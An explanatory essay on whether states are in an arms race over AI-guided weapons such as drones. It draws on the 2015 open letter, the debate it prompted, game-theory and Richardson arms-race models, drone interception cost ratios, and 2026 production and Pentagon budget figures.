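# The arms race in AI-guided weapons: mass production and the prospects for restraint

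## What are AI-guided weapons, and what was the arms-race warning?

An AI-guided weapon uses machine-learning software to find, recognise or follow its target, whether or not a person approves the attack. The best-known examples are drones, many of them small and cheap. In July 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if one major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, others would follow, and that the weapons would become cheap and common because they require no rare raw materials. Armies now order drones in very large numbers, and governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons. Whether governments can still hold back a race depends largely on whether the researchers were right about the cost, and on what follows if they were.

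### From a piloted drone to an autonomous weapon

The simplest armed drone needs no AI. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using its onboard camera, and it often carries explosives. FPV drones that blow themselves up on their targets belong to the larger family of one-way attack drones, some of which fly hundreds of kilometres. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone finds the target, decides to attack it and steers the drone all the way in.

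The radio link is the weak point of this arrangement. A jammer near the target, or a hill that blocks the signal as the drone descends, can cut it in the last few seconds. Terminal guidance is software that steers the weapon over that last stretch. For example, once the pilot marks a truck on the screen, image-recognition software follows the truck from one video frame to the next and flies the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the picture. The drone is then AI-guided but not autonomous, because a person chose the truck.

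An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Harpy circles over an area until it finds something to hit, and its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were military objectives, built the library and set how close a match had to be. Sari still considers Harpy autonomous because nobody chose the particular radar it attacks.

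Harpy also shows that a weapon can be autonomous without AI, since comparing a signal with a list does not require machine learning. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb that Sari discusses alongside Harpy, is closer to what people usually imagine an AI-guided weapon to be. In one mode, the bomb's software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares its camera's images with what it has learned. As Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), not all military drones are autonomous weapons, and not all autonomous weapons rely on AI. Most military drones in service are not autonomous, since a person still flies them or chooses what they hit.

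Diplomats have taken years to agree on even a basic description of these weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, which decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on the description, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group's chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Campaigners use a similar description. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes weapons that choose and attack targets through sensor processing instead of human input.

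According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read into the record two clarifications that help classify real weapons. The first was that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if a pilot can also fly it by hand. The second distinguished a group of targets from a category of targets. Soldiers who send a weapon against a particular formation of vehicles have selected the targets themselves, but if they tell the weapon to attack any vehicle of a certain type and its software works out which objects to strike, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

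An outsider often cannot tell which of these happened. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a given attack. Claims about how many autonomous weapons are in use therefore deserve some caution.

### The letter of 2015 and its chain of claims

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, announced the open letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, helped to organise it. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015), a physicist and co-founder of the institute, reported the first count of signatories as over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. By mid-January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

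The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) covers weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. It does not discuss the intermediate case, in which a person picks the target and software finishes the flight.

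Their argument links several separate claims, and someone could accept some and reject the rest. The first is that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons. The signatories did not say why, but the usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe, so the other responds in kind. They also did not define an arms race. Here it means that rival states build up or improve weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. By this definition, a state is not in an arms race if it buys drones because it is fighting a war and would buy just as many if its rivals bought none.

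States can race to build more weapons or better ones. Britain and Germany did both before 1914. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, had better guns and engines than any other battleship then afloat, and the two countries spent the following years competing to build more battleships. With AI-guided weapons, a race in numbers would be visible in factories and order books, but a race in quality could take place mostly in software, while the aircraft look the same from year to year.

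The letter's supporters feared different kinds of arms race. The letter's text is mostly about mass production, and so about the number of weapons. But George Dvorsky, a journalist who had signed it, described a race in quality in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, with rival AI systems trying to outwit each other at speeds no human could follow. A cap on the number of drones would do little to prevent that kind of race.

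The signatories' next claim was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce and which inspectors can track. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint, meaning something with so few suppliers that whoever controls them limits what everyone else can build. If AI-guided weapons have no chokepoint, arms controllers lose the means of control that has worked best for nuclear weapons. The claim covers only raw materials, though. A drone also needs motors, batteries and computer chips, and one of those could be a chokepoint even if the raw materials are widely available.

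The letter reasoned that because the weapons need no scarce materials, they would become "ubiquitous and cheap for all significant military powers to mass-produce." But common materials don't guarantee easy manufacture. Steel is common, yet good jet engines are hard to build, partly because the work takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down or copy from a design. The letter assumes that drone factories need little of this knowledge, but that is a factual question it doesn't examine.

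The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The Soviet assault rifle is simple and sturdy, many countries have made it, and it has ended up with armies, militias and criminals across much of the world. The comparison is about spread more than destructive power, and it is slightly awkward for people who want a ban, since no treaty ever stopped the Kalashnikov. To convey the importance of autonomous weapons, the signatories ranked them as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Cheap weapons can also change a war through the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. If a defender fires a $100,000 missile at a $1,000 drone, the ratio is 100, and the attacker can keep that up for much longer.

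The signatories expected that it would be "only a matter of time" before the weapons reached the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators who want to control their own people and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. This assumes that major powers mass-produce the weapons and that terrorists obtain some of them rather than build their own. On that assumption a ban looks more promising, because stopping production in a few large states would also cut off the supply to everyone else. That benefit mostly disappears if a competent workshop can make the same weapon from shop-bought parts. Walsh came close to conceding that this was possible a few days later. In The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, he described swarms of armed quadcopters as technology that was "practically on the shelves of hardware stores today".

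The signatories concluded that governments should prevent the race with a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Walsh explained that "offensive" leaves out systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The proposed ban was therefore narrower than the complete, pre-emptive prohibition that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted, as The Cipher Brief pointed out. As evidence that bans can work, the signatories cited the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

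The signatories presented the ban as a way to prevent an arms race. It may be too late for that, since Russell has written in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the weapons "exist now" and are in use in some conflicts. Walsh did not think this would rule out a ban. He argued that armies already had anti-personnel mines when states banned them, and states have since destroyed 46 million.

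### Ackerman's reply

Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist at the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, answered the letter within days. He had already called an attempted ban a mistake in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. In *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, Ackerman (2015) agreed with the signatories that the weapons would be easy to build, and concluded from this that "we’re not going to be able to prevent them from existing".

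Ackerman's reasoning, as reported in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots*, is mostly about commerce. Companies want quadcopters that fly longer, carry more and need less supervision, because people want delivery drones. Armies want the same improvements. He thought it possible that small commercial quadcopters were already as advanced as the military ones, and far cheaper. He didn't expect anyone to stop research into these improvements.

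Two properties of a technology affect how well arms control works: distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of the technology from a civilian one. It may be quite hard, for example, to tell a delivery drone from an armed one built on the same frame. Low distinguishability also hampers verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, told Gizmodo that he sympathised with a ban but had trouble imagining how one could come about, since it is "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization." Integration is how far the technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and civilian economy. The more deeply a state has integrated it, the more it would give up by accepting a ban.

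Ackerman argued that if the weapons are coming anyway, we should make them behave well. He thought that robots could match or surpass soldiers at recognising enemy combatants, because rules of engagement consist largely of questions that sensors can answer, such as whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointed at you and whether it has fired. He compared this with self-driving cars, which would be worth having even if they were only 5 percent safer than human drivers. He answered the concern that such weapons make it easier to resort to force by saying that this has been true since people first threw rocks instead of walking up to punch someone.

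Dvorsky objected that Ackerman had overlooked the words "beyond meaningful human control" and was defending robots that stay within their ethical programming, which were not the ban's main target. This is fair, but it doesn't address the claim that a ban can't work. The reviewer at Vice, who sided with Ackerman overall, made the sharper point that futility isn't really an argument against a ban. He also doubted that well-programmed weapons would spare civilians unless the people who program and command them care about civilians.

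Ackerman and Walsh seem to disagree about what it means for a ban to work. Ackerman's test is whether it can keep the weapons from existing, and he is probably right that it can't. Walsh's looser test is whether it limits their use. He argued that stigma has done this for chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, even though states have broken the bans on them or never joined. A ban might therefore keep most armies from stockpiling a weapon that almost anyone could build. This matters because an arms race requires states to order weapons in volume, not just hobbyists to build them. But the same reasoning also weakens the letter's case, because a treaty that only restrains large orders would do little about the terrorists and warlords the letter's signatories feared. The Cipher Brief raised this doubt.

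Both sides assumed that the weapons would be cheap and easy to make, but they drew opposite conclusions. If so, more states can make them and cheating is easier to hide, which supports Ackerman. Walsh saw the low cost as a reason to hurry. It might also make restraint more attractive to the strongest states, which have the most to lose if everyone else can buy an effective weapon for very little, and Russell has since appealed to that national self-interest. This leaves open whether low cost defeats restraint or makes it both more urgent and more appealing to the states that would have to agree to it.

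## Why would rival states build them?

The security dilemma could drive the race that the letter's signatories predicted. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained it by comparing states with householders. A householder who puts bars on the windows becomes safer without alarming anyone except burglars. States can rarely do this, because most weapons that protect one country can also hurt another, and no world government can enforce a promise not to attack.

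One of Jervis's examples was the Royal Navy, which had to be large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open, but at that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because Germany did have Britain in mind but also knew that Britain could seize its colonies and trade in any quarrel.

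Jervis thought the dilemma was worse when leaders didn't understand it. A government that knows its own weapons are for defence may assume its rival knows this too. If the rival then objects or arms in response, the government takes this as proof that the rival is aggressive and buys more weapons.

### Two games

Jervis used two simple games to show when states can avoid this. In each game, two states choose whether to build a weapon or abstain. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the state that gets it.

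| What the states do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one builds | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 2 for the builder, 0 for the other |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, the state gets a payoff of 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. A promise to abstain doesn't help if they play only once, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

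The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but any of whom might run off after a rabbit. The only change in the payoffs is that a state that builds alone gets 2 instead of 4. A state now does best by abstaining if it expects its rival to abstain, but it should still build if it expects the rival to build. If *p* is the probability that the rival abstains, abstaining is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Abstaining is therefore better only if *p* is above one half, meaning the state thinks its rival is more likely to abstain than to build.

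How much a state must trust its rival before it abstains depends on what happens if it abstains alone. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited in this way the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If the payoff for abstaining alone is −2 instead of 0, the state must be more than 75 percent confident that its rival will also abstain. If the payoff is 0.5, it needs to be only about 33 percent confident. A state that can survive being cheated can therefore wait to see what its rival does.

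The letter's prediction holds in both games, since the best reply to a rival that builds is to build. The games differ in whether a state has a reason to build first, and for AI-guided weapons that probably varies from state to state. A government that wants someone else's territory may well value a lead at 4. A large power that is content with its borders may value it at 2 or less, especially if rivals can copy a cheap weapon quickly and the lead won't last. Quick copying also makes it less dangerous for a state to abstain alone, provided it has time to catch up before it loses a war.

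I therefore expect the Stag Hunt to fit satisfied powers in peacetime and the Prisoner's Dilemma to fit states that want to change borders or expect to fight soon. But a satisfied state will also build if it faces a greedy rival, or wrongly suspects a satisfied one of greed. Cooperation is easier when states deal with each other repeatedly, and Jervis suggested that they split a big bargain into small steps, so that each can check on the other before it risks much.

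Governments don't always consider abstaining. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one and if both did, and it recommended building. It didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

### Richardson's equations

The games treat building as a single yes-or-no choice. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, wanted to describe how two countries' armaments grow over time. He began this work while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations as:

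dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms, so *k* measures something like fear. The term −*ax* is what Richardson called fatigue, the drag from the burden of a country's own arms. The constant *g* stands for grievance, which pushes a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons. The second equation has the same three terms for the other country.

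In the simplest case, the countries are identical and equally armed, and both equations become dx/dt = (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*. If *a* is larger than *k*, arms stop growing when *x* reaches *g*/(*a* − *k*). With the invented values *k* = 0.6, *g* = 3 and *a* = 0.9, armament settles at 3/0.3, or 10. At that level, fear adds 6 a year and grievance adds 3, while fatigue subtracts 9.

Suppose weapons become cheaper and *a* falls to 0.65. Armament then settles at 3/0.05, or 60. Fatigue has fallen by just over a quarter, but the countries end up with six times as many arms because the result depends on the gap between *a* and *k*. If *a* falls below 0.6, each increase provokes more than fatigue can offset, so there is no ceiling. When the countries differ, the condition for a ceiling is that *ab* is larger than *kl*, so one calm or heavily burdened country can steady a frightened rival.

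Observers might take a long time to tell which case they were in. If the countries start with no arms, then after ten years they have about 24 each with *a* = 0.65 and about 39 each with *a* = 0.55. Only the first pair will eventually level off, but a decade of noisy budget figures might look much the same for both.

Cheap weapons may not lower *a*. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* treats *a* as a measure of economic burden, which suggests that they would. But if *x* is military spending, a dollar spent on drones is as much of a burden as a dollar spent on tanks. If *x* is the number of weapons, each cheap weapon is less of a burden, but a rival will also fear one drone less than one bomber, so *k* falls too. Cheapness makes the race less stable only if it reduces the burden by more than it reduces the fear, which means the new weapon must pose more threat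 per dollar.

The model has other limits. Richardson never settled what *x* and *y* measure. As Smith points out, *a* could also stand for bureaucratic inertia, or for the speed at which a country approaches a level of arms it has already chosen, without changing the equation. The model also leaves out budget limits and the decision to go to war. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which rules out treaties almost by definition.

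Richardson's model of arms races also fits real data poorly. He tested it on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew roughly as he expected, but he noted that other wars had no arms race before them. Smith concludes that there is little evidence that such equations stay stable over time. India and Pakistan fit better than most, with signs of a steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear.

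One criticism applies particularly well to weapons that depend on software. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that new military technologies can have increasing returns, so that each further unit of effort yields more than the last. Guidance software is a clear example because it is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy. Under increasing returns, armament may be able to settle at more than one level, and arms control might move both sides from a high level to a low one. I think this is more hopeful than anything in Richardson's original equations, though Smith reports it as a theoretical result and not as something that has happened.

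### The cost of stopping a drone

Jervis judged whether technology encourages an arms race by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If every response needs to be only half as large as the move that prompted it, an extra $100 million leads to $50 million, then $25 million, and the total increase levels off at $200 million. If every response has to be twice as large, the same $100 million leads to $200 million, then $400 million, and spending keeps growing until one side runs out of money or gives up.

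The cost-exchange ratio applies this test to a single attack. The standard example is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia now also builds, with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. An ordinary Shahed steers by satellite navigation, so it isn't AI-guided, but AI-guided drones of similar cost would create the same problem for a defender.

Outsiders can only estimate the drone's price. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates from $20,000 to $80,000 and uses $35,000. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a campaign group, puts the Russian version at about $70,000 in 2025, down from $200,000 in 2022. The missile's price is better documented. The newest Patriot interceptor is listed at $4.05 million in the US Navy's budget request for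 fiscal 2027 and at $5.3 million in the Army's, according to The War Zone's *Patriot PAC-3 Missiles To Arm Navy Arleigh Burke Class Destroyers*. Army Recognition reports an Army request of $12.2 billion for 2,798 of them, or about $4.4 million each.

At $4.05 million, the missile costs about 116 times as much as the $35,000 drone. The table shows how much this ratio changes with the price of the drone and the means of defence. The air-to-air missile is the AIM-9X, which CSIS puts at slightly over $1 million. The interceptor drone is the Ukrainian Sting, which costs about $2,500 according to Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), a Ukrainian article on air defence costs.

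| Defence, with one shot per drone | $20,000 drone | $35,000 drone | $70,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile, $4.05 million | 203 | 116 | 58 |
| Air-to-air missile, $1 million | 50 | 29 | 14 |
| Interceptor drone, $2,500 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty about the Shahed's price changes the ratio by a factor of three or four, but the choice of defence changes it by a factor of more than 1,000. In the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones, according to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*. American forces fired few or no Patriots at drones, and instead used air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million each. Ukraine also relies on machine guns, jamming and interceptor drones. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* judges that cheaper defences have helped keep the ratio favourable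 to Ukraine, although it has also used up expensive Western missiles.

Assuming one shot per drone also understates the defender's costs. Delo.ua gives the example of a unit that fires 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to bring down 100 jet-powered Shaheds. Each drone downed costs $20,000 in interceptors alone, not counting radars, training and overnight crews. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that stopping one jet-powered drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the method.

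Some soldiers think the comparison is misleading. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that commanders should compare the price of an interceptor with the loss it prevents. A $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. He accepts that expensive missiles are a poor answer to cheap drones, but says cheap interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, so a country that cuts back on Patriots to improve its cost ratio may leave itself exposed to them.

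Mitchell is right about whether to fire at a drone that is about to hit something valuable, but the ratio is more useful for deciding what to buy beforehand and for judging how long each side can continue. By late March, Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, according to an estimate cited in El Cronista. Drones can also be cost-effective for an attacker when most of them fail. CSIS found that about 90 percent of Russia's Shaheds didn't reach their targets, which made the cost per target struck about $350,000, compared with around $1 million for Russia's most cost-effective missile.

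A government that spends more on stopping drones than its rival spends on launching them can buy cheaper defences or attack drones of its own. The choice affects whether its rival feels threatened. Jervis argued that the security dilemma nearly disappears when states can protect themselves with weapons that are of little use for attack. Short-range interceptor drones come fairly close to this because they can't reach far into another country. Defensive weapons can still support an attack, though, and Jervis noted that Egypt's air defences made its 1973 attack on Israel possible. Long-range attack drones give a rival more reason to feel threatened. The United States has done both, sending interceptor drones to the Middle East and fielding LUCAS, its own cheap copy of the Shahed.

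### Pilots, reaction time and surprise

Cost explains the demand for cheap drones better than the demand for AI in them, which comes partly from a limited supply of pilots. An ordinary FPV drone occupies a pilot for its whole flight, so an army can't fly more of them at once than it has trained pilots, however many it builds. Terminal guidance should make the job easier to learn, because software takes over for the hardest few seconds, and a weapon that finds its own targets would let one person launch many. The software also helps when jamming cuts the radio link. An army short of pilots would want it even if its enemy had none.

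The need to react faster is more clearly a response to a rival. Jet-powered drones give defenders less time to spot and intercept them. Ukrainian interceptor crews have told the BBC that some Shaheds are now too fast for their drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of the jet-powered type and 91 percent of the others, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. A faster interceptor may need software to guide it if a person can't react in time. The United States sent thousands of one AI-guided interceptor, the Merops Surveyor, to the Middle East, according to the Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*.

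Jervis treated the fear of being hit first separately from the dollar test, because it affects whether a crisis turns into a war more than how many weapons states buy beforehand. Weapons that are easy to destroy on the ground are dangerous in a crisis, because their owner has to use them early or risk losing them. A state can scatter and hide small drones, so it has no need to use them early. But the drones also threaten aircraft, radars and other expensive equipment that is hard to hide, and an enemy that owns such equipment may feel pressed to act first. Hidden drones are also hard for a rival to count, and a government that can't count them may assume the worst and order more of its own.

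### Are states really responding to each other?

Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher, doubted the premise of most of the theory above, that states arm in response to each other. Smith reports that he called this idea "at least highly dubious" and attributed build-ups to the internal demands of each country's armaments policy. Nils Petter Gleditsch, another peace researcher, compiled a long list of possible causes, which includes a rival's moves along with interest groups, authoritarian rule, relations with allies and the pull of new technology.

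Industry is the most familiar domestic explanation. The U.S. Army has awarded a seven-year contract for Patriot missiles worth up to $58.6 billion, partly to give manufacturers a "predictable funding runway" so that they can hire workers and invest in factories. The missiles are scarce, so the contract isn't evidence that industry invented the need. But companies and workers who depend on an order have a strong reason to defend it later, even if the threat has faded. Software firms may come to share that interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a "burgeoning coalition" of arms manufacturers and AI companies.

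States also buy weapons for prestige. When Winston Churchill ran the Royal Navy, he complained that small countries were acquiring great warships they didn't need for their safety, to play a part in world affairs. "It is sport to them," he wrote. "It is death to us." A $500 drone is a poor status symbol compared with a battleship, so I doubt prestige explains large orders of cheap drones. It might explain why a government wants to be seen as a leader in military AI.

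War is probably the strongest alternative explanation. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones at Ukraine in that week of November, and it has to replace them whether or not Ukraine builds more of its own. Replacing drones isn't in itself an arms race, but the improvements look more like one. Ukraine began buying interceptor drones in bulk in 2025. By late November 2026, nearly 60 percent of the drones Russia was launching were jet-powered, and Ukraine had offered developers grants for new air-to-air missiles and radars to shoot them down more cheaply. So a war could determine how many drones each side buys while the rivalry determines what kind. The order of events doesn't prove that Russia was responding to the interceptors, though, since it would have had reasons to want a faster drone anyway.

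Total spending can't show why rival states build these weapons because, as Smith explains, different causes can produce the same figures. Two military budgets might rise together because each government is responding to the other, because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both are worried about a third country. The United States and China could both be buying drones because they have studied the war in Ukraine, and on a chart this would look like a race between them.

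More detailed evidence would help separate these two motives. A state responding to its rival should buy whatever counters the rival's newest weapon, soon after that weapon appears, whereas a state driven by its industry will tend to buy more of what its factories already make. Internal documents can show whether officials based an order on a rival's numbers. Britain openly based its orders on them before 1914, when its policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a ministry that wants money will mention a foreign threat whatever its real reasons. Studying states that have a drone industry but no serious rival would also help.

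Cuts in orders would be better evidence of motive than increases, because industry and prestige both push spending up. If one power reduced its orders and its rival soon did the same, it would be hard to explain the rival's cut by either. If Russia and Ukraine stop fighting and their drone orders collapse, the war was the main cause of those orders. If the orders continue, investigators would still have to find out whether each government was responding to its neighbour or protecting its factories.

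## Are the major powers in an arms race now?

Large orders for drones amount to an arms race only if rival states are responding to each other. Published figures are strong evidence that drone orders have grown very quickly, but much weaker evidence of how many of those drones are AI-guided, and of whether the United States and China are responding to each other or to the war in Ukraine.

### Ukraine and Russia

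Ukraine is the largest wartime producer of drones. In December 2025 its defence minister expected the armed forces to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). In January 2026 a deputy defence minister, Serhii Boiev, announced a plan to make over 7 million drones during the year (RBC-Ukraine, *Миллионы дронов за год*, 2026).

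Other figures for 2026 differ from the ministry's by a million or more in both directions. Lower estimates range from 5 to 6 million drones. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Firsov isn't responsible for production, and his figure leaves out bomber and interceptor drones, which the ministry's plan presumably includes. The 3 million for 2025 counts FPV drones that the army received rather than those that factories made. A growth rate calculated from any two of these numbers would probably compare different things.

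The ministry published its own growth figures in October 2026. Its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries were almost 3.7 times as large. That is a rise of almost 270 percent, so the headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) overstates the increase, and it also treats deliveries as production.

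As a rough check, these deliveries make an estimate of 8 or 9 million believable but don't confirm it. The same agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so if it kept up 3.7 times that rate for all of 2026, it would deliver about 8.9 million, close to Firsov's figure. But if deliveries were already climbing during 2025, the multiple will shrink as the year goes on. The ministry may also have measured "volume" in money, or deliveries of other types of drone may have grown faster than those of FPVs.

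Much of the money comes from abroad. The European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion on 7 October, and €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available by the end of 2026 was still unused, according to the Kyiv Independent. So money was not the only limit on Ukraine's orders.

Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian commander estimated that Russia planned to make 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to *Russia to Produce 7 Million FPV Drones in 2026* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's company blog. Ukrainian intelligence also reported that Russia planned to build about 110,000 long-range drones that year. Ukraine has some reason to publicise high figures, because it is asking allies for air defences. The long-range figure is broadly consistent with the number of launches Ukraine reports, which was more than 1,900 in the last full week of November, or about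 99,000 a year at that pace. However, that week may not be typical, and the launch count also comes from Ukraine.

Ukrainian officials explain their drone orders by what drones do at the front. Boiev said that drones had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, and that the next goal was 100 kilometres. Firsov said that Russian assault groups, which once had dozens of people, now often have only a few. Neither reason depends on how many drones Russia has, since Ukraine would want a deep strike zone even against an army with no drones.

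### The United States

The Pentagon's first attempt to buy cheap drones in bulk fell well short of its goal. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, launched the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field several thousand uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later the armed forces had received hundreds, according to officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards thousands, but the Congressional Research Service also found only hundreds, according to Responsible Statecraft. Officials told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract.

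Replicator's supporters say its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale* also presents it as a source of lessons for reform. But the programme had problems besides slow paperwork. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that some of the drones had persistent technical faults, many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and the Pentagon never obtained software that could command large swarms of different drones. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere.

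In late 2025 the Pentagon merged Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon had asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, called the request the "largest single commitment to autonomous warfare in history."

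The increase from $225.9 million the year before to $54.6 billion looks larger than it is. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of the money would have paid for work that other offices already did.

The request was also far from a commitment. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary annual budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said using reconciliation would give officials more time to spend the money on fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense warned at the time that such a bill was unlikely to pass.

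Neither chamber's spending committee relied on the reconciliation money. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for the group in a bill it approved 34 to 27 in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an "additional" $3 billion in the committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that is in addition to the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, the group would get about $4 billion.

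| Fiscal 2027 | Money for the group | Multiple of fiscal 2026 | Share of proposed defence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request | $54.6 billion | 242 | 3.6% |
| House committee | $1 billion | 4.4 | 0.1% |
| Senate committee | about $4 billion | 18 | 0.4% |

Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed the group among the biggest losers if reconciliation failed. By the end of the year, failure looked likely. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*), and Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January. In early December the effort seemed to have reached a dead end, and Congress still hadn't settled the totals for ordinary defence spending (Defense Daily, *Trump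 Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, told reporters that the final figure would be nearer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion (Defense Daily).

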